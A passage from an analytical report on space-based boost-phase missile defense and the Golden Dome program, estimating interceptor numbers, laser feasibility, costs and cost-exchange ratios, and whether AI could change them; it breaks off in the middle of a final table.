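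Interceptors would also have to be launched before anyone had time to decide whether to launch them. The president would have to delegate authority in advance, and the National Research Council concluded that the decision "would need to be made largely by a computer program", with people confirming only that the system seemed to be working. Civilian leaders would keep control by approving the program's rules beforehand. Many interceptions of North Korean missiles would take place over China, so a false alarm, such as a satellite launch mistaken for a missile attack, could send a volley of American interceptors into Chinese airspace.

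AI could not shorten the decision time in the standard estimates, because they already set it to zero. Better AI could make automatic firing less reckless by recognizing the type of missile and ruling out false alarms within the seconds available. That would be valuable because the alternative is to give people time to check, and the American Physical Society estimates that allowing 30 seconds for this would raise the number of orbiting interceptors needed for one Hwasong-18 from 1,600 to 3,600.

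### Why bases on land, at sea and in the air are too far away

Missiles from North Korea to the United States fly north over China, away from the Sea of Japan, so interceptors on ships or drones there would have to chase them from behind.

The American Physical Society modeled drones carrying interceptors with a top speed of 5 km/s. The drones could protect the whole continental United States from a Hwasong-15 only if they flew over a strip of sea off North Korea's east coast, fired automatically, and faced North Korean air defenses that reached no more than 100 km offshore. If the air defenses reached 200 km, the drones would have almost no safe position. Against a Hwasong-18 fired at Boston from northern North Korea, the society found no usable position outside China and Russia. Ships do worse than drones because the fastest interceptor that fits their launch tubes reaches only about 4.5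 km/s.

A faster interceptor could start from farther away. Kleppner and colleagues describe a 10 km/s interceptor that would weigh twice as much as a Minuteman III ICBM, and they still judged a defense against solid-fueled missiles impractical. From 2002 to 2009, the Pentagon worked on a fast mobile rocket called the Kinetic Energy Interceptor. The National Research Council supported its cancellation, reasoning that the launchers could not safely get close enough for the rocket to be useful, even if it had passed every test.

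Geography helps the defender in a few cases. A North Korean missile aimed at Hawaii would fly over the Sea of Japan, toward any ships stationed there, and the council thought a modified naval interceptor might reach it in time.

Interceptors based on land or at sea cannot reach missiles launched from deep inside a large country in time. Even Iran is too big for this kind of defense unless the interceptors are in the southern Caspian Sea or a neighboring country such as Turkmenistan. China has built silo fields in its northwestern deserts, well over 1,000 km from any sea, and Russia can launch from deep in Siberia. To reach these missiles, an interceptor that can fly only several hundred kilometers before the missile's engines stop would have to be launched from inside the country it was defending against.

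### How many interceptors it takes in orbit

Interceptors in orbit pass over every country, so distance from the coast no longer matters. But they cannot stay above a missile field, so most of them are out of range at any moment. The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors in orbit for each one within range.

The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping a single Hwasong-15 would take at least 400 interceptors in orbit, and a single Hwasong-18 at least 1,600. Stopping ten launched together would take ten times as many.

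The fourfold gap between the two missiles follows from how far an interceptor can fly. Suppose it accelerates at a constant rate *a* to a top speed *v* and then coasts, and that it has *T* seconds in all. Accelerating takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average of half the top speed, which covers a distance of *v*²/2*a*. Coasting at full speed for the remaining *T* − *v*/*a* seconds covers *v*(*T* − *v*/*a*). Added together, these give the interceptor's reach:

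*R* = *v*(*T* − *v*/2*a*)

An interceptor that accelerates at a rate *a* to a top speed *v* gets as far as one that flies at top speed throughout but leaves *v*/2*a* seconds later. The society's model interceptor accelerates at 10 g (ten times the acceleration due to gravity) to a top speed of 4 km/s, so it loses about 20 seconds.

- Against the Hwasong-15, *R* = 4 × (220 − 20) = 800 km.
- Against the Hwasong-18, *R* = 4 × (120 − 20) = 400 km.

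Each interceptor covers a circle of area π*R*², where *R* is its reach. The circle moves with the satellite because the interceptor keeps the satellite's orbital speed. The number of interceptors needed to cover the same part of the Earth varies as 1/*R*², so halving the reach quadruples the number needed.

The same geometry roughly reproduces the totals. Barton and colleagues spread the interceptors over the band between 45° north and 45° south, which has an area of about 384 million km² at the height of the interception. An interceptor with a reach of 400 km uses a little of that descending from its 300 km orbit to a missile at 200 km, so it covers a circle of about 0.47 million km². Dividing the band's area by the circle's gives about 820 interceptors. Real orbits bunch together in some places and leave gaps in others, so Barton and colleagues doubled the result to about 1,640. With a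 reach of 800 km, the same steps give about 390 interceptors for the Hwasong-15. The 2025 study gives the reach against that missile as about 1,000 km, but 800 km fits its total.

Other estimates are similar. Barton and colleagues put the number at 700 for an older type of liquid-fueled missile and 1,600 for a solid-fueled one. The National Research Council's figures were 700 and 1,600 to 2,000, respectively. These studies share methods and some members, so they are not independent checks. But according to Scoles, Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calculated that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within range of every point on Earth. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reported that Congress's budget office estimated that engaging ten ICBMs launched almost together would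 take 7,800 satellites. That is between the American Physical Society's figures for ten Hwasong-15s and ten Hwasong-18s.

The Missile Defense Agency has disputed the society's conclusions more than once. In 2003 it said it still saw "great potential" in boost-phase defense as one layer among several, according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003). In 2022 it cited a report from the Pentagon's testing office to dispute the first edition of the society's latest study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). Secret data probably do not explain the disagreement over boost-phase defense, because the National Research Council's committee had access to the agency's classified information and still recommended that the Pentagon stop funding boost-phase defense.

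The estimates could be too high by up to a factor of two. Satellites spend more time near the northern and southern limits of their orbits, so orbits that just reach the latitude of North Korean launches would need fewer interceptors. The American Physical Society doubts that a defender could achieve the full reduction, because interceptors would have to hit missiles bound for different American cities at different latitudes. Such a constellation would also be less useful against missiles from other countries.

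Other assumptions make the estimates too low. The estimates require only one working interceptor within range of each missile and assume that it hits. In 2003 the society found that the defender would not have time to see whether one shot had missed before firing another. If each interceptor had a 60% chance of success, the defender might want to fire four at once, as planners would with the present midcourse system. Keeping four interceptors within range of one missile takes the same constellation as keeping one within range for each of four missiles, which is about 6,400 interceptors for the Hwasong-18.

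The number of interceptors needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles launched together from one area, because the same interceptors are within range of all of them. Other satellites take about 200 seconds to come into range, and by then a solid-fueled missile has finished burning. At the same rate, 100 missiles like the Hwasong-18 launched together from one region would require 160,000 interceptors. An attack from widely separated sites would require somewhat fewer, since different interceptors would be within range of each site, but the attacker can choose to launch from sites that are close together.

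### What faster reactions and faster rockets would change

The formula also shows how much AI could help the defender by speeding up its reactions, and how much of that gain an attacker could undo. The table applies the formula to some hypothetical cases, starting from the American Physical Society's figure of 1,600. The other totals are new calculations, not the society's estimates. They are for a single missile and ignore the dive from orbit.

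| Case | Flight time (seconds) | Reach (km) | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-18, as the society modeled it | 120 | 398 | 1,600 |
| Defense fires the moment satellites detect the missile | 135 | 458 | 1,200 |
| Defense fires at the instant of launch | 165 | 578 | 760 |
| Missile must be hit within 100 seconds of launch | 55 | 138 | 13,000 |
| Missile must be hit within 100 seconds, defense fires at the instant of launch | 100 | 318 | 2,500 |
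| Interceptor with a top speed of 8 km/s | 120 | 634 | 630 |

Unless the defender fired before the missile was launched, the most that faster sensors and software could do is let it fire at the instant of launch. That would cut the number of interceptors needed by about half, to 760, but the defender would still need hundreds of satellites for each missile in a salvo. The practical gain would be smaller, because an interceptor fired that early would use up fuel correcting its course once the missile's direction became clear. The National Research Council found that firing before the direction was known did more harm than good. The American Physical Society acknowledges that machine learning and better sensors might save some time, but nobody has worked out how much.

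An attacker can undo the gain by building missiles that burn faster. If the defender had to hit a missile within 100 seconds of launch and still needed 45 seconds to fire, the number of interceptors required would rise to about 13,000. Allowing for their descent from orbit roughly doubles that, to about 26,000, because an interceptor that can fly only 138 km uses much of that range to descend. Fast-burning missiles would also burn out at lower altitudes, so the interceptors would have to descend farther. Even if the defense fired at the instant of launch, it would need 2,500 interceptors, more than it needs today, with ordinary reaction times, against a Hwasong-18.

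A missile that accelerates faster carries less, because it needs a stronger, heavier structure and meets more air resistance on the way up. But a country with a good missile industry could probably build one. The fastest interceptor that Kleppner and colleagues modeled has five times the acceleration of a Minuteman III, though it carries only a kill vehicle. If a defender can build that interceptor, it is hard to argue that an attacker could never build a missile that burns out in 100 seconds.

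North Korea has already made one change of this kind. In 2012 the National Research Council saw no sign that North Korea was working on long-range solid-fueled missiles, but warned that it might switch to them and make a new boost-phase defense obsolete. By 2025 North Korea had tested the solid-fueled Hwasong-18 and probably deployed it. Solid-fueled missiles are also easier to move and hide, so North Korea may have wanted them even without a boost-phase defense to counter. By the council's figures, a defense designed in 2012 only for liquid-fueled missiles would have had about 700 interceptors, less than half the number needed against solid-fueled ones.

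Faster interceptors reduce the number needed but increase the total weight in orbit. Doubling the top speed from 4 to 8 km/s reduces the number to about 630. But a rocket has to carry the fuel it will burn later, so its weight rises steeply with its final speed. Barton and colleagues estimated that a two-stage interceptor carrying a 136 kg kill vehicle would weigh 820 kg if its top speed were 4 km/s. With the same assumptions about engines and fuel tanks, an 8 km/s version would weigh about 7,900 kg. With about two-fifths as many interceptors, each almost ten times as heavy, the total weight in orbit would nearly quadruple. Adding stages would make the increase smaller but not eliminate it. The study found that the total weight was lowest at around 4 km/s, which is why later work uses that speed.

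Making the kill vehicle lighter is a better use of research. Barton and colleagues calculated that each kilogram removed would save about ten tonnes across the constellation. Halving the weight of the sensors and electronics, thrusters and fuel tanks would cut the vehicle from 136 kg to 52 kg, and the constellation from about 2,000 tonnes to about 770. AI could plausibly help lighten all of these parts, and electronics have become lighter since 2003. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed a much lighter kill vehicle, but the National Research Council thought it carried too little fuel for steering and the heavier design was more realistic.

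A lighter interceptor is cheaper to build and launch, but it flies no farther in 120 seconds at the same speed, so the defender still needs 1,600 of them. Guetlein told lawmakers in 2026 that Golden Dome would not put boost-phase interceptors into production unless it could do so affordably (Defense One, 2026).

### Hitting a missile that is still accelerating

An interceptor that arrives in time still has to hit a target whose path is harder to predict than a coasting warhead's. The thrust of a solid-fueled missile can vary by as much as 10%, and a missile can also be made to swerve. If its acceleration changes by 1 g, one second later it will be about 5 meters from its predicted position, which is more than the width of its body. Kleppner and colleagues concluded that the interceptor's kill vehicle would have to respond to such changes within a tenth of a second and accelerate at 15 g in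 the last few seconds before impact.

The kill vehicle also has to shift its aim from the missile's exhaust plume to its body. From far away it steers toward the plume, which is very bright. The body is ahead of the plume and is much smaller and cooler, so a kill vehicle that kept following the brightest point would miss. Kleppner and colleagues thought an infrared sensor could locate the body to within about 100 meters. The kill vehicle could then use lidar, lighting up that area with a laser and picking out the body from the reflected light. According to the American Physical Society, nobody had demonstrated a solution as of 2025.

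AI has a good chance of helping to guide the kill vehicle. The vehicle's computer has to distinguish the rocket from its exhaust, estimate how the rocket is accelerating and steer toward it, all within fractions of a second. Engineers can train the AI on images of their own rockets. Foreign missiles differ in size and fuel, but an attacker has less freedom to disguise a burning engine than to change the coating on a decoy balloon. Flight tests against accelerating targets could show whether the method worked. The kill vehicle would still need enough fuel and thrust to carry out the computer's steering commands, which is one reason it is so heavy.

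Hitting the booster may not destroy the warhead. Warheads are built to survive re-entry, and one that breaks loose intact will fall short of its target. Depending on when the interceptor struck, a live warhead could land in Russia, Canada or a less populated part of the United States. Debris from the broken missile would travel with it, so the midcourse defense might have to find the warhead in an unpredictable cloud. An interceptor could aim at the warhead instead of the booster, but the National Research Council thought this would be difficult because sensors can locate the warhead only roughly.

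An attacker could also draw interceptors away from the real missiles by launching cheap boosters alongside them, and the defender would have seconds to notice that the boosters carried no warheads. Boost-phase defense was supposed to avoid this kind of decoy problem, though a convincing decoy in this phase has to be a large rocket with a realistic plume, which costs much more than a balloon decoy.

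### Whether lasers could remove the time limit

A laser's beam reaches a missile almost at once, but it must stay on one spot until the missile's skin weakens and the rocket breaks up under its own thrust or internal pressure. The laser's effective range depends on its power, the width of the beam at the missile and the missile's toughness.

Every beam spreads with distance because of diffraction. Even with perfect optics, the spot is about 2.4 × *λL*/*D* wide, where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *L* the distance and *D* the diameter of the focusing mirror. Doubling the distance doubles the width of the spot and spreads the same energy over four times the area.

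The United States tried to build such a weapon, the Airborne Laser. It was a Boeing 747 with a chemical laser in its body and a 1.5-meter mirror in its nose. The published goals were a power of 3 megawatts and a beam held on a missile for up to 20 seconds, for a total of up to 60 megajoules. At the laser's wavelength of 1.3 micrometers, the spot would be about 1.3 meters wide at a distance of 600 km, and each square meter would receive an average of about 46 megajoules, ignoring losses in the air. At 300 km the average would be about 186 megajoules per square meter, with more at the center of the spot.

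Barton and colleagues estimated that disabling a liquid-fueled missile, which has thin metal walls, takes 32 megajoules per square meter, and that disabling a solid-fueled missile takes 240. A solid-fueled missile is harder to disable because its outer shell is also the chamber in which the fuel burns, so it is built to withstand great heat and pressure. After allowing for the atmosphere, they calculated a maximum range of about 600 km against liquid-fueled missiles and 300 km against solid-fueled ones. A range of 600 km would have been useful against North Korea, but Kleppner and colleagues judged 300 km too short for every case they examined.

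The other difficulty was the atmosphere, where small differences in air density bend parts of the beam in different directions and blur the spot. The aircraft flew at about 12 km to get above most of the air, and it shone two weaker lasers at the missile to measure the distortion. A mirror then changed shape to bend the main beam the opposite way and cancel the distortion. The system destroyed several target missiles in tests, and the main laser reached about 80% of its design power by early 2010, but all the tests took place at ranges too short to be useful. The National Research Council concluded that further testing was unlikely to change this, because a beam aimed low across the sky passes through too much air. Keeping two of these aircraft near one country around the clock would have taken a fleet of seven, and the aircraft were large, slow and within range of enemy missiles.

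Current laser weapons are far weaker than the Airborne Laser was meant to be. As of early 2025, according to the American Physical Society, the US Army had tried lasers of 10 to 50 kilowatts in the Middle East, and the Navy was installing a 60-kilowatt laser on some destroyers. The Army hoped to develop lasers of 100 to 300 kilowatts, at most a tenth of the Airborne Laser's goal, for use against drones, rockets and aircraft. The society reported wide agreement that lasers able to destroy rising ICBMs would not be feasible within 15 years.

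That forecast assumes research continues at roughly its usual pace. Faster research could make the most difference to lasers. An interceptor can reach only as far as it can fly in a few minutes, and making it faster takes much more fuel. A laser's range isn't limited in this way, but depends on how much energy reaches each square meter of the target. That energy is proportional to the laser's power and the area of its mirror, and falls with the square of the distance. In space there is also no air to blur the beam.

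By a rough calculation, disabling a solid-fueled missile from 1,200 km away, four times the Airborne Laser's range, would require a laser with 16 times the Airborne Laser's product of power and mirror area. A 12-megawatt laser with a 3-meter mirror would be enough. Keeping at least one such laser within range would take about 170 of them, by the same coverage formula that gives 1,600 interceptors. If each missile were exposed for 100 seconds and took 20 seconds to destroy, one laser could destroy five, so about 340 lasers could engage a salvo of ten, compared with 16,000 interceptors.

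Building space-based lasers would require several large advances at once. Each laser would need 200 times the power of the Navy's current laser and would have to be light enough to launch. Its beam would have to stay within about one meter of its aim point from 1,200 km away while both the satellite and the missile moved at several kilometers per second. If the laser turned half of its electricity into light, firing for 100 seconds would use about 670 kilowatt-hours, roughly what the batteries of ten electric cars hold. Storing that much energy is not especially hard, but releasing it in 100 seconds is harder, and so is removing the 12 megawatts of waste heat before it warps the mirror.

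AI could help design more efficient lasers, lighter mirrors and better cooling, and could adjust the mirror's shape many times a second. Engineers can measure power, beam quality and pointing accuracy on the ground, so they would know long before any attack whether the research was succeeding. This makes the laser a better subject for AI-accelerated research than an opponent's secret decoys.

The attacker could still make the missile harder to destroy by insulating it or, as critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative suggested, by spinning it. Neither requires a new kind of rocket. If these measures quadrupled the energy needed to destroy the missile, they would halve the laser's range to 600 km, and the defender would need about 680 lasers instead of 170 to keep one within range.

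## Whether AI could make defense cheaper than added missiles and warheads

Interceptors in orbit could reach a rising missile in time, but only if the defender bought hundreds or thousands of them for each missile it expected to face. Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, thinks the physics is sound but "an economics and scalability problem" remains, according to Breaking Defense's *CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate based on bad data* (2026). He acknowledged that he had not yet proved such a system would be affordable on a large scale.

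A missile defense that a country can afford is still a bad investment if a rival can offset each addition to it for much less money. Nitze's 1985 criteria therefore required that enlarging a defense cost less than offsetting the addition. For a defense to meet that requirement today, AI would have to lower the price of interceptors far more than the price of missiles.

### What Golden Dome might cost

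In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a defense broadly able to do what Trump's order requires would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, in 2026 dollars. Just over $1 trillion would buy the system, and the rest would pay to run it.

Space-based interceptors make up $743 billion of the total. *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, an article on the defense news site TWZ, quotes CBO's assumptions. The 7,800 satellites, meant to engage ten ICBMs at once, would cost an average of $22 million each. They would orbit at 300 to 500 km, where the thin upper atmosphere slows them, so the government would have to replace each one about every five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites. The first 7,800 would cost about $172 billion, less than a quarter of the $743 billion, and most of the rest would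 go to replacements.

Launch accounts for less than 5% of the cost of this layer because CBO assumed a price of $500 per kilogram, which it expects new heavy rockets such as SpaceX's Starship to make possible. CBO's 2025 estimate relied on studies from 2004 and 2012 that assumed about $10,000 per pound. According to Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025), their totals ranged from $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors to $831 billion for 2,000, with launch making up $116 billion to $335 billion, or around 40%. Cheaper rockets have already removed most of that launch cost, so further cuts in launch prices would save CBO's system little.

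The other layers cost less than the space-based interceptors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists three midcourse sites with 60 large interceptors each, four sites with 48 smaller SM-3 interceptors each, and 35 regional sites for shorter-range defense. Satellites to track the targets would cost about $90 billion. Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) reported that the 20-year total would fall to $448 billion without the space-based interceptors. CBO concluded that even the full system could not stop a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack.

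Todd Harrison has estimated the cost of several versions of Golden Dome. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives his range as $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, and Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025) reported a higher upper figure. The estimates vary mainly because the versions have different numbers of space-based interceptors. Harrison's version costing roughly $1 trillion has enough of them to hit five missiles in the boost phase, along with 50 hypersonic weapons and 50 warheads in midcourse.

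The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion over the next ten years, up from the $175 billion Trump announced in May 2025. Congress provided about $24 billion in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. Trump asked for roughly $18 billion more for 2027, nearly all of it through a budget bill that can pass the Senate without votes from the other party. In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated that that money was unlikely to come, according to the Arms Control Association.

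### Whether the estimate is too high

Guetlein says CBO priced the wrong system. He says it took old equipment designed to protect small areas overseas and multiplied it to cover the United States. He also thinks CBO ignored 20 years of technical progress in its figures for space-based interceptors. He told a conference in May that CBO had not asked what he was building (Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026)). David Mosher, who heads CBO's national security analysis, said in August that the Golden Dome office had repeatedly refused requests for a briefing (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026)). He said CBO's task was to price Trump's order, regardless of the Pentagon's plans.

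Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at CSIS, makes a milder objection in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ missile defense plan could cost $1.2 trillion*. He notes that CBO had to assume the number and type of space-based interceptors, and he credits it for admitting that it doesn't know what Golden Dome will cost. He also argues that no system can protect the whole country all the time, so the government would rank the places most in need of protection. He thinks Golden Dome is partly meant to stop precise non-nuclear weapons, which an enemy might use in the hope of avoiding nuclear retaliation.

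These objections explain much of the gap between $185 billion and $1.2 trillion, but they imply a smaller Golden Dome. Harrison told Defense One that the gap can only mean the administration is not building what the order described. Guetlein said in September that the program would first address decapitation strikes and rogue nations, which is consistent with Harrison's reading.

His complaint about old technology is worth testing separately, because the price of a space-based interceptor is very uncertain. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) gives the available figures in 2026 dollars. Brilliant Pebbles, which was never built, would have cost $1.3 million to $3.5 million each, and a 2025 proposal from the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, also unbuilt, works out at a little under $12 million each. Spacecraft that flew cost far more. The Clementine probe cost about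 $91 million without its launch, and NFIRE, a 2007 satellite that tested sensors for watching rising missiles, cost more than $110 million. Both were experimental, and mass production would lower the price. But the SM-3 Block IIA, a hit-to-kill weapon that the American military has bought in larger numbers, still costs nearly $30 million, and its price has been rising. CBO's $22 million is a reasonable guess because it falls between the prices of the unbuilt designs and those of the existing hardware.

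The case most favorable to Guetlein is that interceptors could be built as cheaply as SpaceX builds its Starlink internet satellites. The American Physical Society puts Starlink's price at about $3 million a tonne, including launch, and assumes that an interceptor and the satellite carrying it would together weigh 0.6 tonnes. At that price and weight, CBO's 30,000 satellites would cost about $54 billion over 20 years, which would fit within the Pentagon's budget. But the system would still handle only ten missiles at once, so even if Guetlein is right about the total cost, a rival could defeat the defense by building an eleventh missile.

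### The price of one more missile

The American Physical Society estimates that the United States would need 5,500 interceptors in orbit to stop ten Hwasong-15s launched together, with 30 seconds allowed for a decision. Each added missile would require another 550 interceptors, weighing 330 tonnes in total. Using prices from the National Research Council's 2012 study, the society assumed $19 million to $32 million a tonne for the hardware and $13 million to $22 million a tonne for launch. At those prices, the defender would have to spend roughly $10 billion to $18 billion to counter each added missile.

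The society estimates that missile costs about $20 million, based on what the United States paid for Minuteman III. This excludes the warhead, and North Korea's costs may be quite different. But on these figures, the cost-exchange ratio is about 500 to 900.

At Starlink's price of $3 million a tonne, the same 550 interceptors would cost about $1 billion, and the ratio would fall to 50. The society doubts that a military program could achieve such a big improvement. No Pentagon program has yet made such savings on a whole system, and commercial satellite companies often keep prices low by accepting more failures.

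The attacker can raise the ratio by switching to solid-fuel missiles, which leave the defense less time to hit them. But each missile might cost the attacker much more than the society assumes. In July 2024 the Pentagon estimated that Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman III, would cost about $141 billion, or roughly $210 million per missile. That figure is high for one added missile because it includes development, new silos and command centers. The table uses both the society's price and the Sentinel price.

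| Added missile | More interceptors needed | Their cost at 2012 prices | Their cost at Starlink's price | Ratio at Starlink's price, $20 million missile | Ratio at Starlink's price, $210 million missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid fuel, automatic firing | 400 | $8–13 billion | $0.7 billion | 36 | 3 |
| Liquid fuel, 30 seconds to decide | 550 | $11–18 billion | $1.0 billion | 50 | 5 |
| Solid fuel, automatic firing | 1,600 | $31–52 billion | $2.9 billion | 144 | 14 |
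| Solid fuel, 30 seconds to decide | 3,600 | $69–117 billion | $6.5 billion | 324 | 31 |

The lowest ratio in the table, 3, assumes a Starlink price for the defender, an American price for the attacker, a slow-burning missile and interceptors that fire without human judgment. The American price is for Sentinel, which burns solid fuel, so a ratio of 14 or 31 is more appropriate. If AI made commanders willing to fire automatically, it would cut the defender's cost of countering a solid-fueled missile by more than half, without making any interceptor cheaper.

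These ratios cover only the first set of interceptors. An ICBM can stay in its silo for decades, while the defender has to replace its satellites every five years. By CBO's figures, a constellation needs almost four times its initial number of satellites over 20 years. That raises the ratio from 50 to about 190, not counting either side's running costs.

Lair and colleagues reach lower numbers using a model that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990 in support of Brilliant Pebbles. They priced each interceptor at $1.3 million, the bottom of their range, and estimated the satellite's launch weight at 715 kg. SpaceX charges $74 million to launch 17.5 tonnes on a Falcon 9, or about $4,200 per kilogram, so each satellite would cost about $4.3 million in orbit. Against 110 Chinese missiles in the Hami silo field, a defense with 30 seconds before firing would need about 27,300 satellites.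 They would cost $118 billion initially, plus nearly $24 billion a year for replacements. The initial cost is $1.1 billion per Chinese missile, or about 50 times the cost of the missile if it is $20 million.

Lair and colleagues' count of about 250 interceptors per missile is much lower than the American Physical Society's figures for solid-fuel missiles. They assume that interceptors reach full speed instantly, which they acknowledge is generous to the defender. They also assume that interceptors can hit the missile at any time up to burnout. The resulting figures are most useful for comparing one missile with another.

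An attacker could raise the defender's costs by building missiles that burn out faster. Lair and colleagues also modeled four missiles with a 100-second burn, fired from one North Korean base. With the same interceptors and the same 30 seconds before firing, the defender would need about 1,400 satellites for each missile, at a cost of $6.1 billion. That is nearly six times the cost of stopping the Chinese missile, which they assume burns for 190 seconds. Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn would need to be only 5% heavier than an ordinary one. After the time and expense of development, each fast missile might cost the attacker little more than a slow one.

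### How several warheads change the price

When one missile carries several warheads, a boost-phase defense can stop them all with one hit, but a midcourse defense has to stop each one separately.

CBO's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review* estimated that 40 more ground-based interceptors and silos would cost about $5 billion, or $125 million each. Firing four at every warhead would cost $500 million per warhead, even with no decoys. A missile with one warhead would be cheaper to stop in midcourse than in the boost phase, where the defender would have to spend $1 billion on new interceptors even at Starlink's price. If the missile carried ten warheads, the midcourse defense would need all 40 new interceptors, at a cost of $5 billion, while the boost-phase defense would need no more interceptors than it did for one warhead.

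Even a limited attack could involve many warheads. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) describes a coercive strike by Russia or China with a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads, and an unauthorized launch by one Russian submarine with 16 missiles and about 100 warheads. Firing four interceptors at each of the 60 warheads would take 240 interceptors. The three main midcourse sites in CBO's plan would have only 180, so the SM-3s would have to make up the difference. If the space-based layer first destroyed ten of the 12 missiles, ten warheads would remain, and 40 interceptors would be enough. This reduction is the strongest economic argument for combining the space-based layer with midcourse defenses.

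The saving depends on hitting the missile before it begins to release its warheads. Russia's new Sarmat missile will probably carry about ten. Lair and colleagues calculate that about 2,650 interceptors, costing $11 billion, could reach 34 Sarmats launched together, which is $335 million per missile or about $34 million per warhead. But they allowed interceptors to arrive up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when most of the warheads may have left. By the same formula, reaching every missile before its engines stop would take roughly 5,500 interceptors and cost about $69 million per warhead.

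An attacker can force the defender to meet that earlier deadline by giving each warhead its own small rocket instead of having one vehicle release them in turn. Russia tested this arrangement in 2017. The extra rockets add weight, so each missile can carry fewer warheads, but Lair and colleagues expect a country facing orbital interceptors to accept the smaller load.

An attacker can respond to a midcourse defense by adding warheads to its existing missiles, which saves the cost of new missiles and silos. It does better against interceptors in orbit by adding fast-burning missiles with one warhead each. An attacker facing both defenses would have to compromise, because a heavy load of warheads makes it harder to build a missile that burns out quickly. How much this compromise would cost the attacker is unclear, and any claim that a layered defense is cost-effective depends partly on the answer.

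### Which costs AI could remove

Guetlein has said that AI is one of the technologies he needs to reduce the cost of each interception. A Golden Dome spokesperson told reporters in May 2026 that he was looking for ways to cut costs with AI and existing technology, but declined to give details. Pimpale makes a more specific argument from the published accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American satellite launch companies.

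Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending at the two companies. Most of this pays engineers, and the rest pays for test sites, propellant and hardware. Finance, legal work, contracts and sales account for another 21% to 22%, nearly all of it office work. The remaining 31% to 51% is the direct cost of what the companies sell, which includes materials, purchased parts, welding, assembly, launch operations and some engineering.

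Pimpale also cites a measure by Edward Felten and colleagues that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about the same as real estate. This supports his view that the industry does a lot of thinking work. But the measure shows how much AI overlaps with the abilities an industry uses, not how much of the industry's costs AI could eliminate.

A simple formula gives the possible saving. Suppose AI can do a share *s* of the work, measured by cost, and does it *f* times more cheaply. The new cost, as a fraction of the old, is:

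(1 − *s*) + *s*/*f*

However cheap AI becomes, it can't reduce the cost below 1 − *s* of the original cost, the share that AI does not affect. If thinking accounts for 80% of the price of a satellite and AI does it for free, the satellite still costs 20% of its original price.

The table applies this to the two companies' accounts, on the generous assumption that AI does all the research and office work for free. In the middle row, half of production spending goes on purchased parts, and the makers of those parts save as much as the company does. This row reflects Pimpale's point that the price of a component such as a star tracker also includes a lot of engineering.

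| Costs that AI eliminates | Cost reduction if production is 51% of spending | Cost reduction if production is 31% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Research and office work | 2.0 times | 3.2 times |
| Research and office work, with equal savings at suppliers | 2.9 times | 5.5 times |
| Research, office work and 90% of production costs | 20 times | 32 times |

AI could therefore plausibly make a rocket company's products two to five times cheaper without robots or cheaper materials. The tenfold cut that Pimpale forecasts would require AI to also eliminate 68% to 80% of production costs, and the hundredfold cut in his example of a $10 million interceptor would require it to eliminate 97% to 98%.

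Both companies are also young and spend heavily on designs they have yet to sell in large numbers. A factory making 1,600 interceptors a year would spread its design costs over many more units. Design work would then make up a smaller share of each interceptor's price, and materials, assembly and testing a larger share, so AI could save less per interceptor by reducing design costs.

When a rival adds a missile, the cost-exchange ratio depends on the price of the next interceptor, so cheaper development alone would not improve it. The Next Generation Interceptor, the planned replacement for today's ground-based interceptors, is an example. According to the Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion*, the Pentagon's cost office estimated $13.1 billion in up-front costs, including ten interceptors for development. Another $2.3 billion would buy 21 operational interceptors,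 and $2.3 billion would support them over their lifetime. If AI eliminated the whole up-front cost, the program would be about 74% cheaper, but the next interceptor would still cost about $110 million because the government pays for development only once. AI could also lower that price by reducing the engineering and paperwork involved in making each interceptor, but nobody has published figures showing how much of the price comes from that work.

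Launch and operating costs limit how much AI could save on space-based interceptors. CBO estimates that launches would cost up to $36 billion over 20 years and operations another $20 billion. Even if AI made the satellites free, the space-based layer would still cost as much as $56 billion.

The weight of the satellites matters for the same reason. Pimpale's estimate of $20 billion for 100,000 interceptors in orbit is $200,000 each. At the American Physical Society's weight of 0.6 tonnes and CBO's price of $500 per kilogram, launching one would cost $300,000, not including the cost of building it. His estimate could still be right if the interceptors were much lighter. Booz Allen proposed interceptors weighing 40 to 80 kg, but Lair and colleagues report that David Wright found this far too light. Wright expects the kill vehicle alone to weigh 95 kg with its fuel.

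### What it would take to reverse the ratio

Suppose the defender starts with Starlink's price of $3 million a tonne in orbit. SpaceX can launch a Falcon 9 for as little as $15 million, or about $860 per kilogram, which is far below what it charges customers. At that launch cost, the $3 million consists of roughly $0.9 million for launch and $2.1 million for the satellite. The following table shows the effect of reducing these two costs separately, with the decision time still 30 seconds and the missile price still $20 million. The lowest launch price, $20 per kilogram, is Elon Musk's figure for the future operating cost of Starship.

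| Interceptor hardware | Launch price per kilogram | Ratio for a liquid-fueled missile | Ratio for a solid-fueled missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink's price | $860 | 50 | 324 |
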